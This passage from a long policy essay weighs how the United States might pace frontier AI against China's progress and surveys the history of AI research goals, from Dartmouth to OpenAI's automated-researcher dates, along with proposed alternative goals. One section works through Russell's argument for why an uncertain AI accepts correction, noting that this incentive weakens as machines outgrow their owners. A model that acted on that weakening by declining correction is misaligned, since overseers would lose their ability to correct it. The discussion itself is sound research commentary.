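Supporters of such protection rarely mention that it also makes China depend less on the American pace, so each month of progress the United States gives up shortens its lead by 0.67 months instead of 0.5. The lead is still larger with protection than without it if the United States gives up less than 13 months of progress, so protection is worth having. But if China no longer learned from American models, it would have no reason to slow down when the United States did.

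Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth. New American rules make renting much harder. Losing a quarter of its compute would put China only about another month behind, because AI progress depends on the logarithm of compute. For the same reason, limits on compute would slow the United States only slightly.

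If Beren is right that China's progress is more independent, and drafting has been worth, say, two months, a six-month slowdown would leave the United States less than two months ahead, and a year-long one would put China ahead. Uncertainty about drafting therefore matters more than uncertainty about chips, although governments know much less about drafting.

The model leaves out AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI says companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own work, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. The United States would give up that advantage if it limited automated research. Epoch AI also thinks the gap in chips is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it is less sure about the longer run, when China may produce more of its own chips. If so, the United States can slow down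 now with less risk to its lead than it could in the 2030s.

### What China says and what it wants

Beijing responded to Amodei's September essay by calling the proposed slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, added that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and had asked for stricter controls on chips. Guo was responding at least as much to those points as to the proposed slowdown, so his remarks don't show that China would reject a limit that applied equally to both countries.

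Commentators in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, were more direct. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running," according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Neither man speaks for the government, but their suspicion mirrors the American fear that China would race ahead during a pause.

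Chinese executives talk more about chips than about pacing. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem" and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Tencent's president recently told analysts that a shortage of compute would slow the training of its models. Tang Jie of Z.ai (also called Zhipu) said early in 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. But after Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, Tang, who had a new model to promote, replied in June that it "won't take that long".

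It is unclear how many people in China are racing towards AGI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that calling it a race hides how the two countries' goals differ. It says that private investment drives American AI, while state planning drives Chinese AI and favours efficiency, AI in physical machines, and self-sufficiency in chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese firms put adoption first and often publish their models' weights so that anyone can use them. Astral Codex Ten describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in models while it builds up its chip industry and puts AI into factories, robots and weapons. On this reading, Chinese leaders do not really believe in recursive self-improvement, because if they did, they could not accept the lag so calmly.

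Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. AI Under Heaven says the success of ChatGPT convinced Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, that AGI was a good bet, and that DeepSeek might otherwise be working on self-driving cars. Epoch AI also sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the government is moving towards AGI. A state that mainly wants adoption has less reason to race to the frontier when the United States slows down, but it could change its mind if it suddenly had a chance to take the lead.

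### Whether slowing down at home is enough

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, but that beyond that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore combines slower development at home with export controls and measures against distillation, which are meant to extend the American lead, and he also wants the United States to seek coordination with China. This plan is coherent, but the lead may be too short for the extra year or two he hopes to gain, since the estimates above allow about 13 months before China overtakes the United States, and fewer if Beren is right.

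In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years would be too little. He says that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI with confidence. Since no plausible lead is that long, he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

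Lifland and Amodei disagree less about China than about how hard alignment is. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That is much shorter than any estimate of the US lead over China. If a few such delays are enough to solve alignment, the United States can start without China's cooperation, but it would need that cooperation to finish if the work takes a decade.

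Export controls give the United States room to slow down, but they may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Chinese commentators already cite Amodei's request for them as proof that pacing is a form of containment. But a country that fears falling further behind also has more reason to negotiate, and nobody has good evidence about which effect is stronger.

Many American officials reject both plans. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. That is true of a moratorium that lasted for years without Chinese participation, but probably not of a slowdown that delayed progress by a few months.

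Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that a larger lead would persuade people who want the United States to get further ahead before it slows down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She finds that they keep pointing to other Chinese advantages, many of which matter little at the frontier. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. Stories about star researchers returning to China are also misleading, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Anyone who wants a larger lead first should therefore say how many months would be enough.

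After Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. At the end of November, Amodei praised the White House for the hotline and for encouraging further cooperation. The hotline could keep an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI or let either check what the other is building.

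## Learning from the goals AI research has had

A company or country that can slow down still has to decide what to aim for. Funders and researchers have set goals for AI since 1955, and some of those goals changed the direction or speed of research far more than others.

### A summer at Dartmouth

The field got its name from a 1955 grant application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten men spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these if the group worked together for a summer, though they named no test of success. The Rockefeller Foundation had doubts but gave them $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding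 a Revolution* (1999).

The best-known program at the workshop, the Logic Theorist, proved mathematical theorems, but Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had developed it with money from the US Air Force. The proposal's most lasting product was the phrase "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a marketing term that tied together unrelated problems, appealed to a funder and distanced the group from the rival field of cybernetics.

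The goal was so broad that almost any project could count as progress towards it. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how the field split into camps that favoured formal logic, the imitation of human reasoning, or artificial neurons. No camp could prove the others wrong, because they had never agreed on what would count as success. At least in hindsight, the proposal was also wrong to treat people's inability to write good programs as a bigger obstacle than computers' limited capacity.

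### From people to missions

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, turned AI into a large field after 1962. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, believed in funding "people, not projects". One project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

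Officially, the goal was to help commanders control their forces. But Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University recalled that what he and his colleagues knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". The agency's staff found the researchers' military justifications so silly that they wrote their own. The official goal therefore helped bring in money but had little influence on how researchers spent it.

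Congress tried to change this in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. Around the same time, Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office, gave AI its own budget line and asked for more reports and more tangible results.

In Britain, the government's science funding council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to assess the field. His 1973 report was sceptical about AI in general and harsh about robotics. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the report led to a large decrease in British AI research. In the United States, DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a definite mission, which hurt laboratories that had committed to robots.

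Historians disagree about how much the Lighthill report affected American policy. Saul Amarel, a leading American researcher, said the report "didn't affect this country". Congress and Roberts had begun the turn towards missions four years earlier, which partly supports his view. But the report prompted the Defense Department to set up its own review panel, which raised some of the same questions.

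### A target that researchers met

Roberts also wanted a computer that could understand continuous speech. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised against trying. Roberts went ahead in 1971 and asked for a system that could understand a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His own advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five.

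Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a system called Harpy in September 1976. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, compared it with the target:

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many | Three men and two women |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences whose meaning it got wrong | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions |

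Reddy noted that few other five-year predictions in AI research had come true "on time and within budget". DARPA nevertheless ended the programme without funding the second five years.

One reason was that nobody in 1971 had worked out the details of the test. The target fixed the size of the vocabulary but not the difficulty of the grammar, and Harpy understood only sentences that followed an artificial grammar. Hearsay-II, another system from Carnegie Mellon, misunderstood 16% of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one. The choice of speakers also mattered. When Harpy had to recognise spoken digits without first adapting to each speaker's voice, its error rate rose from 2% to 7%, and over the telephone it reached 11%. Some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed.

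Licklider thought the project had "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it". In his account, DARPA ended it because the researchers had not produced an impressive device to show people. The written target did not mention such a device, so the researchers had met a goal that was not quite what DARPA wanted.

The programme's most useful result was a by-product, a system called Dragon built by James Baker, a student at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon relied on the probability of one sound or word following another. Harpy copied Dragon's network of possible sentences but left out those probabilities. Harpy met the target, but methods like Dragon's later became dominant in speech recognition, and in 1997 the company that Baker founded with his wife Janet sold a popular dictation program. A target with a deadline can evidently favour the wrong design. ARPA still got the right one because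 it had funded several approaches at once.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Its engineers aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, at least a thousand times what a typical workstation of the time could manage.

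DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme the next year and committed $1 billion over ten years. It wanted faster computers and better machine vision, speech and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from specialists). War on the Rocks describes a layered plan, with parallel computers at the bottom to provide the power, military applications in the middle and AI at the top. DARPA also chose three demonstrations: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles.

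Koch and Peterson say the Japanese project prompted DARPA to spend the money. Japan's planners had justified their project by the need to stop following American companies, though they can't have been responding to Strategic Computing, which did not yet exist. Once both programmes were running, officials in each country could cite the other's programme as a reason to continue.

The rivalry raised spending quickly. Federal funding for AI research in the United States grew from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share that went to applied work rose from 58% to 69%. Funding for basic research also almost doubled, to $86 million.

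A matching gain in what AI could do is much harder to find. DARPA's contractors had trouble meeting the programme's most prominent milestones. The Japanese project had spent about $400 million by 1992. Its last prototypes reportedly reached the bottom of the target range for speed, but they did not hold conversations, and hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Both programmes had encouraged special machines for reasoning with symbols, and cheap general-purpose computers overtook those machines.

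DARPA was also badly placed to notice problems early. In *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned, Roland and Shiman (2002) found that the agency's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. The researchers avoided embarrassing one another in meetings, so the managers watched for "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" (quoted in Koch and Peterson).

Some benefits came unexpectedly, from work outside the three demonstrations. A former head of the agency later claimed that a single program, which planned the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1991, had justified everything the agency ever spent on AI. That may be an exaggeration.

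### Moore's law becomes a schedule

The cheap computers that beat both programmes came from an industry whose main goal had started as a forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the prediction to a doubling every two years, and people kept calling it Moore's law even though the change cut the expected growth over a decade from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold.

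To make smaller components, a chip maker needs other companies to supply better lenses, chemicals and machines at the same time, and none of them wants to invest years ahead of the others. From the early 1990s, the American semiconductor industry published roadmaps that listed how small components should be in each coming year and which technical problems nobody had yet solved. Companies in Europe and Asia later joined. Suppliers planned their research around these targets, which made the industry more likely to meet them. Moore described his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

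The schedule worked only as long as each step was physically possible and customers would pay for it. When the steps became too difficult and expensive, the industry gave up the international roadmap in 2016. Before that, the roadmap had made companies go faster. In the late 1990s, manufacturers feared that competitors would reach the next step early, so they tried to get there first, and the planned interval between steps shrank from three years to about two. In effect, a company could expect to survive only if it moved at least as fast as the published schedule.

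### Benchmarks as a goal for the whole field

The dispute over Harpy also led DARPA's managers and researchers to agree in advance on how to judge results when the agency returned to speech recognition in 1984. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. DARPA would choose a task, provide a shared set of examples and score each system on recordings outside that set. The winner would get the grant, but everyone would have to explain their methods.

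Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 between a rule-based system from Reddy's group and a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won easily. Theorists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", and the two camps had argued for thirty years before two years of contests settled the question.

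Other parts of AI copied the method, and conferences and companies began to run their own contests. Eventually the main conferences rarely accepted a paper without a record score. DARPA had announced a policy for speech recognition, but nobody announced that the whole field should aim to raise accuracy on shared tests.

The most famous contest used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every competitor by more than ten percentage points. Its design resembled that of a 1989 network with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, but graphics chips allowed its creators to use 60 million. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that three pioneers of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, later called this result the catalyst of the revolution in their field.

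Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks then narrowed AI research to one approach. They interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning grew rapidly, while work on its main competitors stagnated. Researchers used to plot how many examples a method needed to reach a given accuracy, which encouraged methods that learn from little data. Tables showing only final accuracy largely replaced those plots. If careers depend on record scores, the safest plan is to make small improvements to the method that holds the record.

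*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that the process reinforced itself. Large neural networks are so hard to understand that reviewers struggled to judge them without benchmarks, so the field relied on benchmarks even more.

Benchmarks can't fully explain why the field narrowed, because for their first 25 years researchers still used a wide variety of methods. In the 1990s and 2000s several families of methods went in and out of fashion, and all were reasonably competitive. The field narrowed only after large datasets and fast parallel chips gave one family, deep learning, a big advantage. Koch and Peterson accept this and also blame the companies that could afford the chips. A simpler explanation for part of the change is that deep learning worked better, and researchers would have switched to it under almost any sensible way of judging results. Benchmarks probably made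 the switch faster and more complete.

Benchmarks also sped up the field in general. A researcher with a shared test can find out within days whether an idea works, and everyone else can copy it if it does. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* remarks that benchmarks broke the statisticians' rule of locking test data away and "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". By 1999, the National Research Council had observed that contests in speech recognition spread successful techniques quickly to all the participants, but may have reduced the range of techniques they tried.

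Anyone who chooses a benchmark therefore has some power over the direction of research. DARPA held that power in the 1980s. By 2022, according to Koch and Peterson, the US government was spending a little over $6 billion a year on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together were spending at least $20 billion.

### AGI as a company's purpose

The Dartmouth ambition to build a generally intelligent machine fell out of fashion when the promises of the 1980s failed. Researchers kept working on speech, vision and translation, often without calling it AI. In the early 2000s, a small group wanted to return to the old ambition and needed a name to distinguish their goal from this narrower work. Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a book. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence", and Google bought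 the company in 2014.

OpenAI began in 2015 as another competitor in AI, partly because of a fear of Google and a belief that AI development was inevitable. In an email to Elon Musk that May, which later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

As a goal, AGI resembles the Dartmouth proposal more than Roberts' target. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither this definition nor the company's later one includes a test. The goal attracted money and people, and gave those people a reason to want to be first. It gave engineers little help in choosing between experiments, and those choices depended more on benchmarks and customers. Koch and Peterson suggest that commercial tasks brought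 the field closer to general AI than decades of theorising about the mind. Some critics want companies to replace AGI with a different goal.

### OpenAI's dates

In October 2025 OpenAI set much more specific targets: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information described these dates as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, while OpenAI later called the first one a goal. The difference is important because only a goal requires someone to act on it. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the project had become OpenAI's "North Star" and brought together the company's work on reasoning, agents and interpretability. The dates seem to have worked as a goal inside the company.

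On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace.

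OpenAI judged its own success and did not specify what success rate would count as passing. In the preceding six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This doesn't contradict the claim, since interns need help too. But the definition uses the word "can", which covers both a system that succeeds nine times in ten and one that succeeds one time in ten. By contrast, the speech researchers of 1971 had to get their error rate below 10%. The intern target is also easier to meet because it includes human direction. The 2028 target will need a clearer line between supervising a system and doing part of its work.

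A company that publishes such a date is choosing a pace. Suppose that the intern can handle tasks that take a person three working days, or 24 hours, and that an automated researcher would have to handle projects that take three months, or about 520 hours. Going from one to the other requires

log₂(520 / 24) ≈ 4.4 doublings.

The 18 months between the two dates would allow about four months for each doubling, close to the 131-day doubling time METR estimated for the period since 2023. If OpenAI moved the second date to March 2029, each doubling could take almost seven months, which is near METR's estimate for the period since 2019. OpenAI has not defined its researcher by the length of a project, so these numbers are only an illustration, but a later date would allow slower growth.

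OpenAI does not treat the date as binding. It says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily desirable, and that it will slow or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. It did pause some training after the attack on Hugging Face. Its own figures also show how hard it is to slow one project while a larger goal stays in place. After it placed new security restrictions on its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but increased work on other models made up about 85% of that decline.

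Other companies, such as Anthropic or Google, could treat the public date as one to beat, as chip makers did with their roadmap, or as a sign that they have until 2028. There is no good evidence yet of either reaction.

### What made a goal effective

| Goal | Money | Test | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1955 | $7,500 | None | One summer | A name and several rival camps |
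| Speech understanding, 1971 | $3 million a year | Vocabulary, errors and speed | 5 years | Met, then dropped |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | About $400 million | Inferences per second | 10 years | Speed roughly reached, wider aims missed |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | $1 billion planned | Three military demonstrations | 10 years | Trouble with major milestones |
| Moore's law | Chip makers' own investment | Components per chip | A new step every few years | Guided the industry for decades |
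| Benchmarks | Grants, then company budgets | Score on a shared test | None | Changed which methods people use |
| OpenAI's research intern, 2025 | Not published | OpenAI's own measurements | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |

Researchers ignored goals that had no consequences for them. ARPA's grantees could disregard military usefulness because they got their money anyway. Benchmarks influenced the same community a generation later because grants, and then publications and jobs, depended on the scores. Budget size mattered less. Sears started with very little money but changed the field more than the billion-dollar programme around him.

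Frequent results also helped, because a yearly contest or a new generation of chips every two or three years let people correct mistakes while they still had time. The managers of Strategic Computing, a ten-year program, had no reliable way to track its progress.

The speech programme shows how people can meet a goal and still lose their funding. Its sponsors had not agreed on the test or said what they would do if the researchers passed it. Benchmarks and roadmaps avoided this problem because there was always another record to break or another step to reach. That is useful for anyone who wants progress to continue, but such goals don't define when people have done enough.

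People tend to exploit whatever a precise measure leaves out, and they can do so without cheating. Reddy's group followed the rules when it chose an easy grammar, and researchers who stopped caring how much data a method used were doing what conferences rewarded. As more money and prestige depend on a measure, the people who set it need to think more carefully about what it leaves out, and they will have to change it more often.

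None of these goals was to go slower. The closest case is Lighthill's report, which slowed AI research in Britain while work continued in other countries, and Lighthill was worried about waste, not danger. The history is therefore stronger evidence that a shared target can speed up an industry than that it can slow one down. Chip makers followed their roadmap voluntarily because they would have lost customers by falling behind, whereas a company could lose customers by keeping to a maximum speed.

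## Choosing a goal for AI development and writing it down

A goal can affect the speed of AI development even if it sets no deadline. Someone who wants the most capable model possible always has a reason to train a bigger one, whereas someone who wants to detect a particular cancer can stop when the detector works. People have proposed at least six goals for the field, and most are reactions to the goal that frontier companies already have.

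### AGI or superintelligence

The usual argument for aiming at general intelligence is that it would help with every other aim. A system that could do most intellectual work could look for drugs, design power stations and write software, so nobody would have to choose between these goals. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom made a version of this argument based on safety, listing superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early because it could advise people on policy and speed up defences against other dangerous inventions. He added that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself "at some point no matter what".

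This is a reason to hurry only if waiting would add more risk than it removes. Suppose other causes bring a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk. Waiting a year then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. If researchers could use that year to cut the chance that superintelligence itself causes a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, waiting would remove ten times as much risk as it added. Hurrying makes sense only when another year of safety research would reduce the risk by less than 0.1 points. This comparison counts only catastrophes. Anyone who also counts the people who would die of curable diseases that year will want to stop waiting sooner.

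The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg adds in *Differential Technology Development* that superintelligence might create risks it can't handle. People are superintelligent compared with most animals, and they still invent things they can't control.

Critics also complain that nobody can tell when developers have reached the goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to tie AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very popular chatbot could pass that test, while a brilliant scientific system could fail it because the company gave it away.

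Supporters of AGI reply that the term needs a better definition. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that compares AI with skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. A "competent" system would do at least as well as 50% of these adults, and an "expert" one at least as well as 90%. A scale like this would help people agree on how advanced AI is, but they would still have to decide at what level to stop and who should benefit.

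### Beneficial intelligence

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as it became more capable. Thousands of people signed it, including many AI researchers. Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and published 23 principles from it. The first is that the goal of AI research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Another is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both signed the principles. Six years later their companies were racing to release chatbots.

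Almost anyone could sign the principles because almost anyone can describe their work as beneficial. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell tried to define "beneficial" more precisely. Researchers had considered a machine intelligent if it could be expected to achieve its own objectives, and Russell wanted them to build machines that could be expected to achieve ours instead. Since nobody can write those objectives out in full, he wanted the machine to remain uncertain about them and to learn about them from what people do.

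Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 100 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 80. Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28.

If the machine asks first, and the owner forbids the action only when it would harm her, asking is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. If she judges wrongly with probability *q*, asking is worth

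0.6(1 − *q*) × 100 − 0.4*q* × 80 = 60 − 92*q*.

The machine should therefore ask if she is wrong less than about 35% of the time. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley have studied a more general form of this decision.

The example also suggests that the method could fail as machines come to know more than their owners. The owners will make more mistakes by comparison and the machines will be less uncertain, so the machines will have less reason to ask. People's objectives also conflict. For example, a landlord and a tenant may want opposite things from the same machine.

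Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept benefit to people as an overarching goal, if the field must have one. But they want both evidence that a technology meets people's needs and a democratic way to settle disagreements about those needs. "Beneficial" is more useful as a test of other goals than as a goal.

### Many specific aims

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly propose replacing the single goal with many. They describe six traps that make it hard to choose goals well, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

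| Trap | What goes wrong | How AGI makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | Companies and journalists use "AGI" as if everyone agreed on its meaning |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute | Researchers can present almost any result as progress |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat ethical or political choices as technical | A definition of intelligence hides a view about which abilities matter |
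| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck selects the goal | Defining AGI by economic value suits the companies that sell it |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about its use | "General" has at least eight meanings in AI research |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected people and outside experts have no say | A few rich companies design a system meant for everyone |

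They recommend setting specific goals, trying several approaches to each, and giving other disciplines and the people affected a larger role. Their best historical argument is that the field neglected neural networks for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems. If researchers had spread their efforts more evenly, they might have noticed the mistake sooner.

A field with many aims may find it harder to raise money than one with a single exciting ambition, though. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes need a shared goal, as with climate change. Making a goal specific doesn't avoid most of these traps either. Benchmarks are very specific, and researchers chased records on them long before AGI became fashionable. The paper's authors also doubt whether ARC, a series of reasoning tests whose creator wanted to encourage new approaches, does more good than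 harm.

The table is a good guide to what people should argue about before they adopt a goal, but it is less useful for changing the pace of AI development, because a company could adopt a hundred specific aims and pursue them all by training a single, increasingly capable general model.

### AI that assists workers

In "Can we have pro-worker AI?" (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson say AI could give people new tasks and help less-trained workers do more expert work, but they expect companies to automate too much if nobody intervenes. One reason is that the United States taxes labour more than machines. Acemoglu and other colleagues estimated the rates at more than 25% for labour and about 5% for equipment and software. If a worker and a machine each cost $100 before tax, the worker would cost about $20 more after tax, so a company might automate the job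 even if the machine did it slightly worse.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that machines that imitate people weaken workers' bargaining power, while machines that do what people can't create new kinds of work. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every job that existed then. The Greeks would have had plenty of pots and free time, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

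Drago adds that companies selling assistive AI have the best chance of success before mass automation begins, because they need customers with wages. He points out that Matthew Barnett of Mechanize has himself guessed that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Mechanize expects that governments would still share the wealth through taxes and benefits. Drago replies that many governments with large oil revenues did not depend on their citizens' work and so neglected them. Drago and Mechanize disagree about whether people could keep their political power once nobody needs them as workers.

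This goal is hard to turn into instructions for an engineer, because the same program can assist one worker and replace another. If a coding agent doubles what each programmer can produce, the number of jobs will fall unless customers want twice as much software. Developers don't control demand, but they do have some influence over who gains. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer service workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% on average, with the largest gains for beginners. That is good evidence that AI can help less skilled workers in the short run, but employers might later decide they need fewer of them.

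### Systems that advise but do not act

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues (2025) propose building AI that has no goals of its own. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would include a measure of uncertainty in their output. Researchers could use the system to study diseases, for example, and companies could use it to monitor other AI and block any action with too high an estimated probability of harm.

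In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is neither general nor autonomous.

An impatient user could turn an adviser into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Bengio's design could still help, because the adviser could refuse to answer dangerous questions, and someone would have to convert it deliberately. A court would find it easier to blame that person than to work out why an autonomous system did something nobody had asked for.

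### A safer order of arrival

*Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks*. He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how quickly different technologies develop and perhaps which comes first. The forum page *Differential technological development* points out that this approach is compatible with believing that someone will eventually build every important technology.

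Sandberg describes three ways to reduce the danger. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology, like the locks that the United States began adding to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power does for coal. The locks are also a warning about adding safety late, because the armed forces resented them and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

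A substitute can become competitive if someone pays for it early. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments doubled. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes

log 0.1 / log 0.8 ≈ 10.3 doublings,

or about 1,300 times the original shipments. Governments can afford the early doublings because the quantities are small, but the later ones need a mass market.

It is also easier to start a protective project than to stop a dangerous one, because a single funder can start a project, while everyone has to cooperate to stop one. Suppose ten laboratories consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Now suppose ten funders consider a valuable protective project, and each has a 70% chance of failing to see its value. The chance that they all turn it down is 0.7¹⁰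 ≈ 3%.

The aim is to shorten the time people face a danger without protection. If a dangerous capability arrives at time *D* and the protection at time *P*, people are exposed for *P* − *D*. Bringing the protection forward by nine months shortens this period as much as delaying the danger by nine months, so a government could fund research on protections and also pace AI development.

Unfortunately, research often affects both when a protection arrives and when the danger does. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. The method, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide a model's training, then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. If a project brings the protection forward by six months but the danger forward by eight, people are exposed for two months longer.

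Dangerous technologies can also be hard to recognise. Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his research on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to develop stealth bombers. Sandberg admits that his approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. Defences can be dangerous too. *Beyond Defensive Technology* observes that a country with better bunkers might be more willing to start a war.

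Encryption is one of Sandberg's clearest examples of good timing, because companies and governments are developing codes that can resist quantum computers before anyone has built one powerful enough to break existing codes. But according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major standards for such codes. Even if the standards survive, a defence prepared against one technology may be vulnerable to another.

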